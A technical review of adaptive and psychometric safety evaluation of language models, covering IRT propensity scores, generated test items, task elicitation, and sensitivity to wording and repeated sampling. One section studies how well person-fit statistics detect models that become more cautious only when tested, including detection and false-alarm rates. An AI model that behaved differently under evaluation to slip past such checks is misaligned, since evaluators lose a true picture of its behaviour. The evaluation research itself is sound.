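When told to be extremely introverted, four of the twelve models were estimated to be extraverted. The estimate for NVIDIA's Nemotron was 2.74 at an instructed level of −3, with a standard error of 0.14, although it was −0.78 at −2. The study describes Nemotron and GPT-4o as resisting the instruction. Another possible explanation is that a model that fails nearly every item could be at either extreme, and the fitting program picked the wrong one. GPT-4o and Gemma 3 also got the same estimate at −3 (1.44, with a standard error of 1.96), which looks more like a failed fit than a coincidence.

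A small standard error did not always mean a good fit. With no instruction, GPT-4o and o1 both got an estimate of −1.34 for risk aversion, with a standard error of 0.02, about a tenth of the usual size. But the measure of fit was slightly negative, which normally means that the formula predicted the answers worse than a constant success rate would. In contrast, o1's estimate for ultracrepidarianism at −3 was −13.68, with a standard error of 393. The study fitted θ without a prior, so the estimate could become extremely low when the answers were compatible with any sufficiently low value. A prior would have kept the estimate in range, but it would not reliably correct estimates on the wrong side.

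The instructions and the rubrics grade preferences on the same seven levels, so a model that applies its instruction as a rule will answer much as the rubric predicts. Even where the match is good, the correlations therefore show only that the items are in roughly the right order. The same items might not detect a bias that a model acquired in training.

### Predicting answers to other questions

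Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also examined whether propensities help predict performance on other tasks. They used 360 questions with accompanying passages, and half the questions could not be answered from their passages. A model inclined to answer beyond its knowledge, a tendency called ultracrepidarianism, should do badly on that half. For each model at three instructed levels, they trained a classifier to predict which questions the model would get right. One version used ratings of each question's demands on 18 abilities, and another also used the question's band for ultracrepidarianism.

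Each classifier's score is the chance that it ranks a question the model got right above one the model got wrong, so 0.5 means guessing. Adding the bands raised this score by about 0.02 on average, from just under 0.7. The score rose in 18 of the 27 reported combinations of model and level, and fell in eight.

They then repeated the comparison on six existing benchmarks, including questions from the SAT and the LSAT, using bands for three propensities. When the classifier predicted answers on a benchmark missing from its training data, the bands raised the score by 0.019. The gain was only 0.0015, which was not statistically significant, when all six benchmarks were in the training data.

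These comparisons don't quite support Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' conclusion that propensities estimated on one benchmark predict behaviour on held-out tasks. The classifiers received the items' bands but not the models' estimated θ, and they learned how the bands related to success from the model's own answers to other questions in the training data. A direct check would combine the θ estimated from the 359 ultracrepidarianism items with the band of each new question, and compare the predicted chance of success with the actual answers. This matters for a short test because the test produces only an estimate of θ.

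The results support describing an item by a band instead of a single ideal point. On the 360 questions, classifiers that used both edges of the band beat those that used only its midpoint in all six comparisons, five of them significantly. A midpoint of 0 can describe an item that requires strict neutrality or one to which the propensity is irrelevant, and only the band's width distinguishes the two.

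### A battery of 28 propensities

The battery that Romero and colleagues released in October 2026 extends this approach to 28 propensities, including altruism, conformity and the need for power. GPT-4o wrote the 8,376 items, each meant to separate two neighbouring levels of one propensity. GPT-5.1's ratings matched the intended bands exactly for 30.5% of the items and to within one level at both ends for 83.2%.

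One level is a large error on a seven-level scale. In the earlier example, a model at −2 passes an item with a lower edge at −2 about 52% of the time. If the edge were really at −1, the model would pass 19% of the time, and if it were at −3, 81%. An adaptive test using the wrong edge would misinterpret the answer and then choose the next item badly.

Agreement was lowest in the range where most ordinary models are likely to be. The exact match rate was 60% for items with bands from −2 to +3, but about 8% for items with an edge at 0, which should separate an unbiased model from a mildly biased one. The exact match rate also ranged from 6% for psychopathy to 62% for cooperativeness.

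The check compares one language model's target with another's interpretation of the same rubric. It does not measure any model's behaviour, and both models could make the same mistake. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that the bands have no ground truth.

Failing an item in this battery indicates which side of the band the model is on, because every band reaches one end of the scale and so has only one edge at which behaviour should change. For example, failing an item with a band from −2 to +3 points to a low θ. But the evaluator has to treat the +3 end as open. If +3 is entered in the formula as an edge, the formula predicts that a model at +3 will fail about half the time, whereas the item's writers expect it to pass.

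Some of the banks are also too small for much adaptive selection. The conformity bank has 48 items, eight for each of the six intended bands, while fourteen others have 420.

### Detecting models told to be more cautious

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used instructions for a different purpose, to see whether improbable answers reveal a model that is more cautious on a test than it normally is. Their person-fit statistic is

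l_z = (L − E)/S,

where L is the logarithm of the probability of the observed answers at the model's estimated θ. E and S are the mean and standard deviation that L should have if the answers follow the 2PL.

Suppose a test has four items with equal discrimination, and a model should pass them with probabilities of 0.95, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.05. If it passes the two easiest and fails the others, l_z is 0.7. If it passes only the two hardest, l_z is −6.5, even though the total score and the estimated θ are the same. If all four probabilities were 0.5, as in a perfectly matched adaptive test, every pattern would be equally likely and S would be 0, so l_z would be undefined.

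On 196 HarmBench items, the statistic flagged 80% to 100% of runs in which a model was cautious on only some items, depending on the wording of the instruction, but only 35% of runs in which the model was cautious on every item. The same threshold flagged 10% of ordinary models. A repeat with 100 items and one of the wordings gave almost the same results.

These percentages come from few runs. The 35% is 11 of 31 runs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 21% to 53%. The three wordings also gave quite different results, at 18%, 20% and 70%.

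Comparing θ with an earlier estimate for the same model took 40 items and flagged 84% of the runs with uniform caution, which raised θ by a median of 1.69. Together, this comparison and the person-fit check detected 94% to 97% of runs, whether the caution was selective or uniform. The 10% false-positive rate is for the person-fit check alone, and using both checks adds the comparison's false alarms.

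Even a 10% false-positive rate is a problem if altered behaviour is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models are selectively cautious during tests, and the statistic flags 90% of them. It would flag 45 of them and 95 ordinary models, so about two-thirds of the flags would be wrong. A flag therefore justifies a closer look at a model but doesn't prove that the test changed its behaviour.

A new model has no earlier θ to compare with, and an earlier estimate is useful only if the model behaved normally when the evaluator made it. A developer may also have trained the latest version to be more cautious, which would raise θ for a legitimate reason. The evaluator with a new version every week would have to distinguish such improvements from caution that appears only in tests, and θ alone can't do that.

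Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tried to recognise models from their individual answers. They compared 500 new answers from each of 16 services with answers already on record, and identified 13 of 14 distinct models. This method could reveal that a provider has replaced a model even when θ has barely changed, but it needs many more answers than a short test.

### Instructed and trained tendencies

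Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that models told to change their behaviour may be easier to detect than models trained to do so. The same caution applies to measuring propensities, since evaluators mostly want to measure tendencies that came from training.

There is some evidence that models told to act out a trait behave differently from models fine-tuned to have it. *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared the two for traits such as paranoia. The instructed models treated paranoia as a task and kept adding safety disclaimers, whereas the bias in the fine-tuned models was more persistent. A multiple-choice test could give both kinds of model the same score because it would record only the final choice.

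Training can also link two behaviours, so that an instruction to show one brings out the other as well. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) gave models an instruction meant to bring out one behaviour and checked for another that the instruction didn't mention. In models that had already been fine-tuned, the second behaviour appeared in 45% to 56% of answers on average, depending on the pair of behaviours. It never appeared in models without that fine-tuning. A profile test tried only on models told to change one propensity at a time could therefore seem to separate traits better than it would on fine-tuned models.

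Models with deliberately trained tendencies would be a better reference. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned seven base models on answers to psychological questionnaires, producing versions with narcissism, psychopathy or Machiavellianism and others with the opposite traits. The battery of 28 propensities has items for all three, so an evaluator could check whether an adaptive test correctly tells the models with each trait from those with its opposite. These tendencies are still not entirely separate from instructions, because the researchers included a system prompt that described the model as simulating personality profiles.

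*More Than Just Style* (2026) makes a fuller comparison by giving the same tasks to four versions of a model: the base model, the base model with an instruction, a trained version, and the trained version with an instruction that opposes its training. It compares the size of the differences as well as their direction, since a trained tendency can persist in a weaker form despite an opposing instruction. An evaluator could run an adaptive test on the same four versions. If the instructed and trained versions got the same θ but then behaved differently on new items, instructions would be a poor substitute for training in such experiments.

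## Live tests that write their own prompts

A fixed bank of prompts becomes less useful over time. Developers may train on its prompts, on purpose or because copies are on the web, and a model can then pass those prompts without handling similar ones any better. Models also improve until nearly all of them pass nearly every prompt. Adaptive selection can delay this second problem by concentrating on the hardest prompts, but it can't help once every model passes those too.

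*Raising the Bar* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenAI's GPT models to illustrate the problem. Toxic output fell with successive versions on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings for a model to continue. But newer prompt sets drew much more harmful text from GPT-3.5 Turbo, so an evaluator who relied on the old benchmark would have overestimated the model's safety. A live test writes new prompts for the model being tested instead of reusing old ones.

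### GETA: writing items to a chosen difficulty

Jiang and colleagues first posted their method, GETA (Generative Evolving Testing of Values), in 2024 and published the current version in 2025. GETA covers social bias, ethics and toxicity, and starts with 5,000 existing items for each. It uses the two-parameter logistic model, with θ standing for "value conformity", or how well a language model's answers fit the values being tested.

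GETA combines two small neural networks with an item generator. One network estimates an item's difficulty and discrimination from several models' answers, and the other estimates a model's θ from its own answers. The generator, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, takes a difficulty and a discrimination and writes an item to match. Training fits all of them to the bank together by maximising a lower bound on the probability of the data:

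log p(x, y) ≥ E[log p(y | θ, d)] + E[log p(x | d)] − KL(d) − KL(θ)

Here x is the text of the items, y is the scored answers, and d is the items' difficulties and discriminations. The first term is high when the estimates predict the answers well. The second is high when the generator, given an item's properties, assigns a high probability to its actual text, so the generator learns from this term what easy and hard items look like. The KL terms penalise estimates of d and θ that are far from a standard normal prior.

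The test then runs as follows:

1. Give each model 50 items of medium difficulty from the bank, and estimate its θ.
2. Set the target difficulty equal to θ, where an answer is most informative, and choose a fairly high target discrimination.
3. Have the generator write 100 items to match the target.
4. Put the new items to every model in the study four times, and estimate the items' actual properties from the answers.
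5. Add the ten items closest to the target to the model's record, and re-estimate θ.
6. Save the items that missed the target by more than 0.5. Once there are about 640 of them, fine-tune the generator on these items and their actual properties.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until there have been ten rounds.

The fine-tuning in step 6 lets the generator go beyond the original bank. If an item turns out much harder than requested, the generator learns from it what a harder item looks like.

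GETA keeps its prompts fresh, but testing a model this way takes many answers. Although each final estimate uses about 150 items, the generator writes 1,000 for each model tested. All eight models in the study answer each item four times, which makes 32,000 answers per model tested.

The generator controls difficulty well. Jiang and colleagues had it write 500 social bias items at 25 levels of difficulty, then measured how often two models failed them. Intended and measured difficulty had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94. When they instead prompted GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the original Llama 3 8B with ten examples and asked for items at each level, the correlations ranged from −0.44 to 0.11.

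GETA's new items resemble those already in the bank. On a measure of similarity in meaning, the new items scored 0.31 against the bank, compared with 0.30 for other items from the same benchmarks and 0.12 for items from unrelated datasets. New wording prevents a model from passing by memorising the bank, but a developer could still train a model on the same type of question.

### How well GETA's estimates hold up

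To check validity, Jiang and colleagues correlated the estimates for the models with their scores on public safety leaderboards, on unseen items from GETA's own generator, and on datasets they had kept out of its training. They rescaled the correlations so that 0.5 means no relationship, but the table gives the ordinary correlations, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | Leaderboards | Unseen GETA items | Other datasets |
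|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | 0.89 (0.26 to 0.99) | 0.93 (0.74 to 0.98) | 0.67 (0.08 to 0.91) |
| Ethics | 0.85 (0.11 to 0.98) | 0.83 (0.44 to 0.96) | 0.64 (0.03 to 0.91) |
| Toxicity | 0.58 (−0.46 to 0.95) | 0.90 (0.63 to 0.98) | 0.44 (−0.26 to 0.83) |

The results for unseen items are better evidence of reliability than of validity, because the same generator wrote these items, although language models outside the study reworded them. A high correlation therefore mainly shows that GETA gives similar results on new items of the same kind. The other two columns are better tests of validity, but their intervals are very wide. The leaderboard intervals are as wide as they would be with only five models, so some of the eight were probably missing from the leaderboards. For toxicity, the evidence from outside GETA is compatible with no relationship.

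It is also unclear how much the generator contributes. Across all checks, the average correlation was 0.75 for the full method and 0.72 for a version that chose items from the fixed bank. Writing new items helped with social bias, where the average rose from 0.64 to 0.83, but the fixed bank did slightly better on ethics and toxicity. The method used to estimate θ and the item properties made a bigger difference, since a fixed-bank version with an older estimation method averaged 0.52.

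This comparison may understate the value of new items. The eight models, which include GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 2, date from 2023 and early 2024, and the bank may still have been hard enough for them. A generator should help more with models that pass almost every item in the bank.

Romero and colleagues have since used GPT-4o to write items at specified levels for their battery of 28 propensities. GETA's results are a reason for caution, because GPT-4o couldn't match a requested difficulty in those tests when it was prompted only with examples. The battery's written rubrics may have made the task easier.

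### Task elicitation: describing failures in words

GETA produces a number for each trait. *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (Brown, Balehannina and colleagues, 2025) instead uses new questions to produce written descriptions of what a model gets wrong.

Their method begins with a seed evaluation, in which the target model answers an existing benchmark. A second language model, the profiler, reads groups of these questions along with the target's answers and reasoning, and whether each answer was correct. The profiler then proposes a way the target might fail and writes new questions to test the idea. For example, if the target accepted a false claim that appeared twice in a question, the profiler might repeat a false claim in questions on other subjects.

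Brown and colleagues keep only the questions that the target answers incorrectly. They use a judge to check correctness and an embedding model to check that the questions are varied enough. Another language model then proposes short descriptions of the remaining questions and the hypotheses behind them. After merging duplicates, the program repeatedly adds the description that most helps a small language model predict the text of the whole set. The final descriptions are the "tasks" in the target's profile.

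Starting from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the method found that OpenAI's o3-mini was prone to hallucinate when a prompt repeated untrue statements. GPT-4o tended to confuse historical law with current law. Among legal questions about contracts, precedents and statutes, o3-mini had trouble with those that relied heavily on hypotheticals. Seeing the target's reasoning helped the profiler write harder legal questions, but generally didn't help with TruthfulQA. Models other than the target also answered many of the legal questions incorrectly.

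The forecasting questions test whether a model's probabilities are consistent. If a model gives event A a 50% chance, and event B a 40% chance provided that A happens, it should give a 20% chance to both happening. This test doesn't require waiting for the outcomes. One finding was that Claude 3.5 Sonnet overestimated the connection between quantum computing and artificial general intelligence.

The inconsistency score depended heavily on which model wrote the questions:

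| Target model | Questions by DeepSeek-R1 | Questions by Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.37 |

Changing the profiler, which writes the questions, nearly doubled the score, while changing the target moved it by less than 0.1. Scores of 0.33 for one model and 0.62 for another would therefore mean little unless the same profiler had tested both. Even then, the profiler might be better at finding one model's weaknesses than the other's. Politics, economics and sport also made up a smaller share of the questions as the search went on, so the final questions were not a balanced sample of forecasting topics.

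### Choosing questions with a model that predicts answers

In a third approach, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the question-and-answer histories of many respondents to predict a new respondent's next answer from the previous ones. The program then asks the available question with the highest expected information gain about a separate set of target questions. This approach needs neither a difficulty scale nor a hypothesis about failures.

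They tested this on people answering opinion polls, students answering maths questions, and objects in the game Twenty Questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied the answers for the objects. None of the respondents was a language model under evaluation. In each trial, the program chose from 20 ready-made questions to predict the answers to five others.

Choosing questions this way helped most when the respondent gave unusual answers. On target questions where fewer than 30% of respondents gave the same answer, the relative gain in accuracy over random choice was larger than average. For the students and objects it was more than ten times the average gain, and for the poll respondents it was five times. This would be useful in safety testing, where evaluators often most need to find the model with an uncommon weakness.

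The fine-tuning was essential, though. When Wang and colleagues used the original Llama model to choose questions in Twenty Questions, accuracy on the unusual answers was almost 15% lower than with randomly chosen questions.

This method doesn't write questions, but it could be combined with one that does. The predictor takes the text of a question as input, so it can estimate how informative a new question would be before any respondent has answered it. GETA needs answers from eight models to make that estimate. Finding enough histories for training is difficult. The Twenty Questions dataset has 800 objects, while the largest safety calibration so far has only 192 models.

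### Why a search for failures doesn't give a rate

The main objection to using these tests for a behaviour profile is that searching for failures finds examples of them but doesn't measure how often they occur. Suppose a model fails 2% of ordinary prompts. A live test searches for weaknesses and ends up with 100 prompts, of which the model fails 60. That 60% failure rate describes the selected prompts and is little help in estimating the 2%.

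For instance, the search might have found that the model gives bad medical advice when a user claims to be a nurse. If 1% of ordinary prompts are of this kind, they account for 0.6 percentage points of the 2% overall failure rate, or 30% of all failures. If only one in 10,000 is, they account for 0.3% of all failures. The live test would give the same 60% failure rate in both cases.

The 60% is no better for tracking changes. If the developer fixes the problem with nurses, the next search may find a different weakness and again report 60%, even though the model has become safer. If the model's failure rate on ordinary prompts instead doubles to 4%, a search that stops at 100 good examples could still report 60%. In GETA, every model should fail about half the items written for it, because the generator targets that rate.

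Brown and colleagues report descriptions instead of scores, partly because scores from adaptive evaluations are hard to interpret. The descriptions help a developer see what to fix, but an evaluator can't tell from them whether this week's version of a model is safer than last week's.

### Three ways to recover a rate

One reply is to calibrate the difficulty of the new prompts. If the evaluator knows how hard the 100 prompts are, they can estimate θ from a 60% failure rate and use the two-parameter formula to convert θ into a failure rate on ordinary prompts. GETA's design makes the estimate possible. The conversion requires ordinary prompts on the same difficulty scale and assumes that the same trait determines the answers to both sets of prompts.

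The conversion is also very sensitive to error. If every prompt has a discrimination of 1.5 and a model fails 60% of the selected prompts but 2% of ordinary ones, the ordinary ones must be about 2.9 units easier. If the evaluator's estimate of that gap is wrong by half a unit, the predicted failure rate on ordinary prompts will be 1% or 4% instead of 2%. A GETA item also has to miss its target by half a unit before it counts as a mismatch.

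A predictor like the one Wang and colleagues trained could replace the difficulty scale. If its target questions were a random sample of ordinary prompts, it would estimate failures on ordinary prompts directly. But it would need records of many models answering such prompts.

Another reply is to weight the results. The evaluator gives each prompt a weight w equal to its frequency in ordinary use divided by its probability of selection, and estimates the failure rate as

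(1/n) Σ wf,

where f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. This requires knowing both frequencies, and every kind of ordinary prompt must have some chance of selection. If all 100 prompts are about nurses, no weighting can recover the failures on other subjects.

Suppose the evaluator fixes this by testing 100 nurse prompts and 100 random prompts of other kinds. If nurse prompts make up 1% of ordinary use, the weighted estimate has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. That is worse than the 1.0 points from 200 random prompts, because most failures are outside the group the search found. If nurse prompts make up 3% of ordinary use and account for 90% of failures, the standard error falls to about 0.5 points. Weighting therefore reduces the number of prompts needed only when most failures are in the group the search found.

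The simplest solution is to run a separate random sample of ordinary prompts and use the live test only to find examples. This requires a large enough representative set of prompts. Four failures in 200 prompts give an estimate of 2%, but the 95% range runs from about 0.8% to 5%. Narrowing that to within one percentage point either way takes about 750 prompts, many more than a short test would use but far fewer than the 32,000 answers GETA collects per model.

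### Errors by the question-writer and the judge

A live test uses questions that nobody has checked, and it tends to favour the faulty ones. GETA treats an item as difficult if most models fail it, so an item with a mistaken scoring rule can look very hard. In the social bias test, a model must choose which of two options better completes a sentence, but either choice counts as biased. One of the hardest generated items describes a person who was "cold and formal with his subordinates" and offers "The CEO" or "The janitor". GPT-4 chose the CEO, since a chief executive typically has subordinates, and its answer was counted as biased.

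Statistical checks may not catch items like this. Unlike most questions with a wrong answer key, the CEO item could have high discrimination, because models that decline to choose will pass it and models that follow the instruction will fail. The test would then partly measure how readily models answer either/or questions, which may help explain why Llama 2 7B came last of the eight models on the original social bias items but first on GETA's. Jiang and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 70B did worse than the 7B version because it put too much emphasis on following instructions.

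The judge can be least accurate on the items that are most useful to a live test. For everyday moral questions, GETA relies on a classifier that was right 89% of the time on a standard test set but only 66% of the time on a harder one. As the generator produces more difficult scenarios, the classifier's accuracy is likely to fall, and the program will count some of the classifier's mistakes as evidence about the model.

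Keeping only the failures makes this worse. Suppose a profiler writes 1,000 questions and the target fails 50 of them. If the judge catches all 50 but also marks 4% of the good answers as failures, it adds 38 false failures. The profile would be based on 88 questions, 43% of which the target answered well. If the judge makes the same mistake repeatedly, the false failures can also form a convincing pattern, so the evaluator should have a person or a different judge check the failures before summarising them.

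Another useful check is to repeat the test with a different question generator. Jiang and colleagues tested three models with generators built on Llama 3 8B and Phi-3 Mini, and concluded that the choice of generator made no significant difference. The models ranked in the same order with both, but the gaps between them changed. Phi-3 Mini scored 1.49 units above GPT-3.5 Turbo with the Llama generator and only 0.01 units above it with the Phi-3 generator, so an evaluator could have reported either a large difference in bias or none.

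## Experiments that change the wording or repeat the question

A model that refuses "How do I pick a lock?" may answer it the next time someone asks. It generates its words partly at random, so a second attempt can start differently and end in full instructions. The provider may also have changed the system that runs the model, for instance by storing its weights at lower precision. Rewording the prompt to "What is the way to pick a lock?" can also change the answer, even though it asks for the same thing. If the evaluator adds that the lock belongs to a neighbour who is on holiday, there is a good reason for the answer to change.

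Random sampling, changes in serving and equivalent rewording are all sources of error. A model that refuses a prompt on 70% of attempts has a real tendency to refuse it, but a single answer is a poor estimate of that tendency. A change in serving can affect users too, but an evaluator who doesn't know about it will attribute the difference to training. Equivalent wordings make the same request, so a difference between the answers doesn't come from anything in the request that a profile should measure.

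Unlike a paraphrase, a new framing changes the situation, and a good model should respond to that. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) cites a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs in which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object was on a box instead of in it. An object on a box is in plain sight, so the right answer presumably changed and GPT-4 failed to adjust. Averaging over framings can hide what an evaluator most wants to know. If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests that look like a test and 75% of those that look like ordinary use, the average of 85% describes neither situation.

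### Asking the same question again

Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, give a formula for how much repeated answers help. Suppose a test asks n items k times each, and the model's chance of passing varies between items with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The variance of the average score is

σ²/n + (μ − μ² − σ²)/(nk).

The σ²/n comes from the choice of items, and the rest comes from the randomness of the answers. Repetition reduces only the randomness.

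The quantity μ − μ² − σ² is easy to estimate because it is half the average rate at which two answers to the same item disagree. For an item with pass probability p, two answers disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of one answer. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured disagreement by sending the same items to the same model services again. For the median service, the disagreement rate was 2.8% on items from Do-Not-Answer and 25% on items from TruthfulQA. The table shows the standard errors these rates would imply for a test with a pass rate of 0.7.

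| Test | At 2.8% disagreement | At 25% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 40 items, asked once | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| 40 items, asked ten times | 0.070 | 0.049 |
| 400 items, asked once | 0.023 | 0.023 |

To estimate the average over a large bank, it is always better to ask 400 different items once than to ask 40 items ten times each. Repeats are more useful when the evaluator cares about those 40 items in particular, for example because every version of the model is tested on them. The choice of items then adds no error, and if two answers to the same item differ 25% of the time, asking each item ten times instead of once reduces the standard error from 0.056 to 0.018.

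The gap between 2.8% and 25% may come more from the judges than from the models. A classifier scores Do-Not-Answer, while TruthfulQA's judge compares an answer's text with reference answers and applies a similarity threshold. A slight change of phrasing can push an answer across that threshold without changing its meaning. But the two benchmarks also contain different items, so the comparison doesn't isolate the judge. Rescoring the repeated TruthfulQA answers with a second judge would help show how much the judge contributes to the gap.

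A model's answer at temperature zero, where it always chooses the most likely next word, may also be untypical. Zhang, Cai and Chen tested four open models on four capability benchmarks, sampling 50 answers per question. On MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 29.0% across its sampled answers but scored only 24.8% at temperature zero. In a safety test, a model that complies with a request on 30% of sampled attempts could refuse it every time at temperature zero, so an evaluator would get a consistent result but miss the compliance that users see.

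### Changes in the service

The formula assumes that each answer varies independently of the others. Zhang, Cai and Chen's own results suggest that this isn't always true. On MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 12,187 questions, the gap between their best and worst runs with one answer per question was 1.3 points for Qwen 2.5 7B, 1.5 for Ministral 8B and 10.0 for Llama 3.1 8B. If they compared 50 runs, independent sampling should produce gaps of about 1.2, 1.5 and 1.0 points respectively. The formula therefore fits Qwen and Ministral very well, but something must have affected many of Llama's answers at once. The paper doesn't identify the cause, which could be a fault in some of the runs or in how the program extracted the answers.

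Services that host models can change in the same way. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues list several possible causes that leave the model name unchanged, including a different provider handling the request, a different inference program and lower numerical precision. One service in their study gave different answers on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items than it had two months earlier. When they repeated the questions close together, its answers differed on only 2.0% of items, so random sampling can't explain the change. If that short-term figure had been 25%, the median across services, a rise to 33.6% would have been much less conclusive.

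The comparison can also show when two names refer to the same model. Two catalogue entries disagreed with each other on 8.0% to 9.4% of items, slightly less than either disagreed with itself. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues concluded that both probably served the same weights.

### Two prompts, two months apart

*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, from September 2026, combined repetition with rewording. It gave nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, seven human questionnaires with 157 items in total. Each model completed the full set five times in English and five times in Chinese, with a new conversation for every item. The researchers then repeated the whole procedure with a second prompt.

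Repeated profiles were similar enough that a classifier trained on four of the runs could identify which model had produced the fifth from its answers 81% to 83% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Accuracy was lower across languages, at most 78% from English to Chinese and 73% from Chinese to English. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini were among the most consistent models across repeats, and Kimi K2 was less consistent.

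The second prompt differed very little from the first. For example, "You are now completing" became "Please complete the following", while the response options and the rules for answering stayed the same. Scores for the two GPT models changed relatively little. Other models' scores changed more, in some cases more in one language than in the other. Scores on a questionnaire about moral values changed the most.

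However, the researchers acknowledge that updates to the services could account for some of the difference, because they used the first prompt in April 2026 and the second in late June. Another problem is that they measure sensitivity as the average absolute difference between matched runs with the two prompts. Random variation alone makes this figure greater than zero, so an erratic model will seem sensitive to wording even if the wording has no effect. Subtracting the typical difference between two runs with the same prompt would give a fairer figure.

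The study's retry rule also hides some instability. If a model declined to rate an item or gave an unusable answer, the program asked again, up to five attempts in total, and kept the first valid rating. This is reasonable for a questionnaire, but it would invalidate a refusal test. A model that refuses a harmful request on 80% of attempts has a 67% chance of complying at least once in five, in which case the program would record only the compliance.

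### Five versions of every part of the prompt

*The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough experiment on wording. The researchers gave two personality questionnaires to 13 open models from the Llama, Qwen, Ministral and Gemma families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt told the model to answer as one of five personas, such as a 28-year-old do-it-yourself enthusiast who likes street photography and yoga. The researchers wanted to know whether the persona affected the answers more than the wording did.

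The researchers wrote or collected five versions of each of four parts of the prompt: the persona's description, the task instruction, the questionnaire item, and the symbols for the answer options (such as 1 to 5 or A to E). Combining these gives 625 prompts for each persona and item, all intended to mean the same thing. They read the probability that the model assigned to each of the five options rather than sampling answers.

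To compare two prompts, they calculated how far probability has to move along the five-point scale to turn one prompt's option probabilities into the other's. If one prompt makes the model certain to answer 3 and another makes it certain to answer 4, the distance is 1. On the Big Five Inventory, a standard 44-item personality questionnaire, the average distance between supposedly equivalent prompts ranged from 0.50 to 1.05. The smallest Qwen model had the highest value. The two 14-billion-parameter models scored 0.58 and 0.59, which is still more than half a step on the scale.

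In most models, changing the instruction or the option symbols affected the answers more than paraphrasing the persona or the item. Qwen models were especially sensitive to instructions and Llama models to symbols. Some small models hardly reacted to certain changes, which Schwager and colleagues attribute to a failure to process that part of the prompt. Stability alone therefore doesn't make a profile useful, since a model that picked option 3 regardless of the prompt would also be perfectly stable.

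The researchers then calculated how much of the variation each part of the prompt explained. Their "artifact share" is the amount explained by the four kinds of wording, divided by the amount explained by wording and persona together. Suppose for one item the persona explains 20% of all variation, the instruction 12%, the symbols 8%, the item wording 3% and the persona's wording 2%. The artifact share is 25/45, or 56%. The share exceeded 50% for most items in most models. It was lower in larger models, but at 14 billion parameters it was still above 50% for some items.

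Much of the variation remained unexplained. It can't come from random sampling, because the researchers read the probabilities directly, so it must come from combinations of prompt features, such as an instruction that matters only with certain symbols. An evaluator therefore can't correct for wording just by adding a fixed amount for each instruction.

The 50% line is less meaningful than it sounds, because whether a result crosses it depends on how much the personas differ. The description of the do-it-yourself enthusiast doesn't show whether she is talkative. If the other four descriptions don't either, even an ideal model would answer "Is talkative" similarly for all five personas, and small effects of wording could outweigh the differences between them. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that their personas may give too little information about the traits. Personas with plainly opposite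 traits would make a stronger test.

Some of the rewordings also change the meaning. The enthusiast "sometimes procrastinate[s] on financial reviews" in the original description, but in one rewrite she has financial struggles and feels the weight of economic pressure. One instruction is to respond in a way that matches the description, while another is only to rate how much the statement applies. The first could well make the persona more influential. Replacing the option symbols 1 to 5 with A to E doesn't change the question, so any resulting change in the answers is the clearest case of a pure artifact.

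Evaluators of ordinary models could use the same design with models in place of personas. The artifact share would then measure the effect of wording relative to the differences between models, which is what matters for a behaviour profile.

### How much comes from reading out the answer

Some apparent sensitivity may come from how researchers extract answers. Schwager and colleagues cite *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua et al., 2025), which argues that exact-match scoring and option probabilities exaggerate models' sensitivity to prompts. For example, a new instruction might make a model begin with "I would say agree" instead of "4". This changes the probabilities of the option symbols even though the model's opinion is the same. String-matching judges have a similar weakness.

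In Schwager and colleagues' experiments, most models gave 10% to 15% of the probability to words that weren't valid options, which could distort the results. But the two largest Qwen models gave less than 2.2% to such words and still had average distances of about 0.6, so poor formatting can't explain all of the sensitivity.

This doesn't rule out the other half of the objection, because a model's most probable first symbol can differ from the answer it would write out in full. The researchers say their design would also work with repeated written answers, but that their results can't show whether the artifacts would remain. Their findings apply most directly to multiple-choice tests scored from option probabilities. To test refusals in free text, an evaluator would need to repeat the experiment with a judge that handles varied phrasing well.

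### Framing and refusals

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' experiment on instructed caution gives some idea of how much a change of situation can affect refusals. Its system prompts also told the models that they were being evaluated. When the caution applied to every item, θ rose by a median of 1.69, which would increase the pass rate on an item with a discrimination of 1 from 50% to 84%. The largest rise was 3.94.

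However, the experiment can't separate the effect of framing from obedience, because the prompts included instructions on how to behave. A cleaner test would keep each request the same and change only a fact about the situation, such as whether the user is a locksmith or whether the conversation is part of an evaluation. Including harmless requests would show whether the model was getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or just refusing more.

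The framing of a prompt can also change how consistently a model behaves. *Trait and Consistency Evaluation* (Brom, Di Oliveira and Weigang, 2026) tested five models on three capability benchmarks using plain, step-by-step and adversarial prompts, with five repeats of each. Under adversarial prompts, smaller models became more accurate but much less consistent, and average scores alone would have shown only the improvement in accuracy.

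### Why more items don't cure a template effect

Suppose an evaluator has many acceptable templates for the same test, and the model's true pass rate varies between them with a standard deviation of τ. If a test asks n different items once each, spread evenly over T templates, the standard error of its average score is approximately

SE = √(τ²/T + μ(1 − μ)/n).

The μ(1 − μ)/n is Zhang, Cai and Chen's formula with one answer per item, and τ²/T is the added error from the choice of templates. With τ = 0.06 and a pass rate of 0.7, the results are:

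| Items | Templates | τ²/T | μ(1 − μ)/n | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
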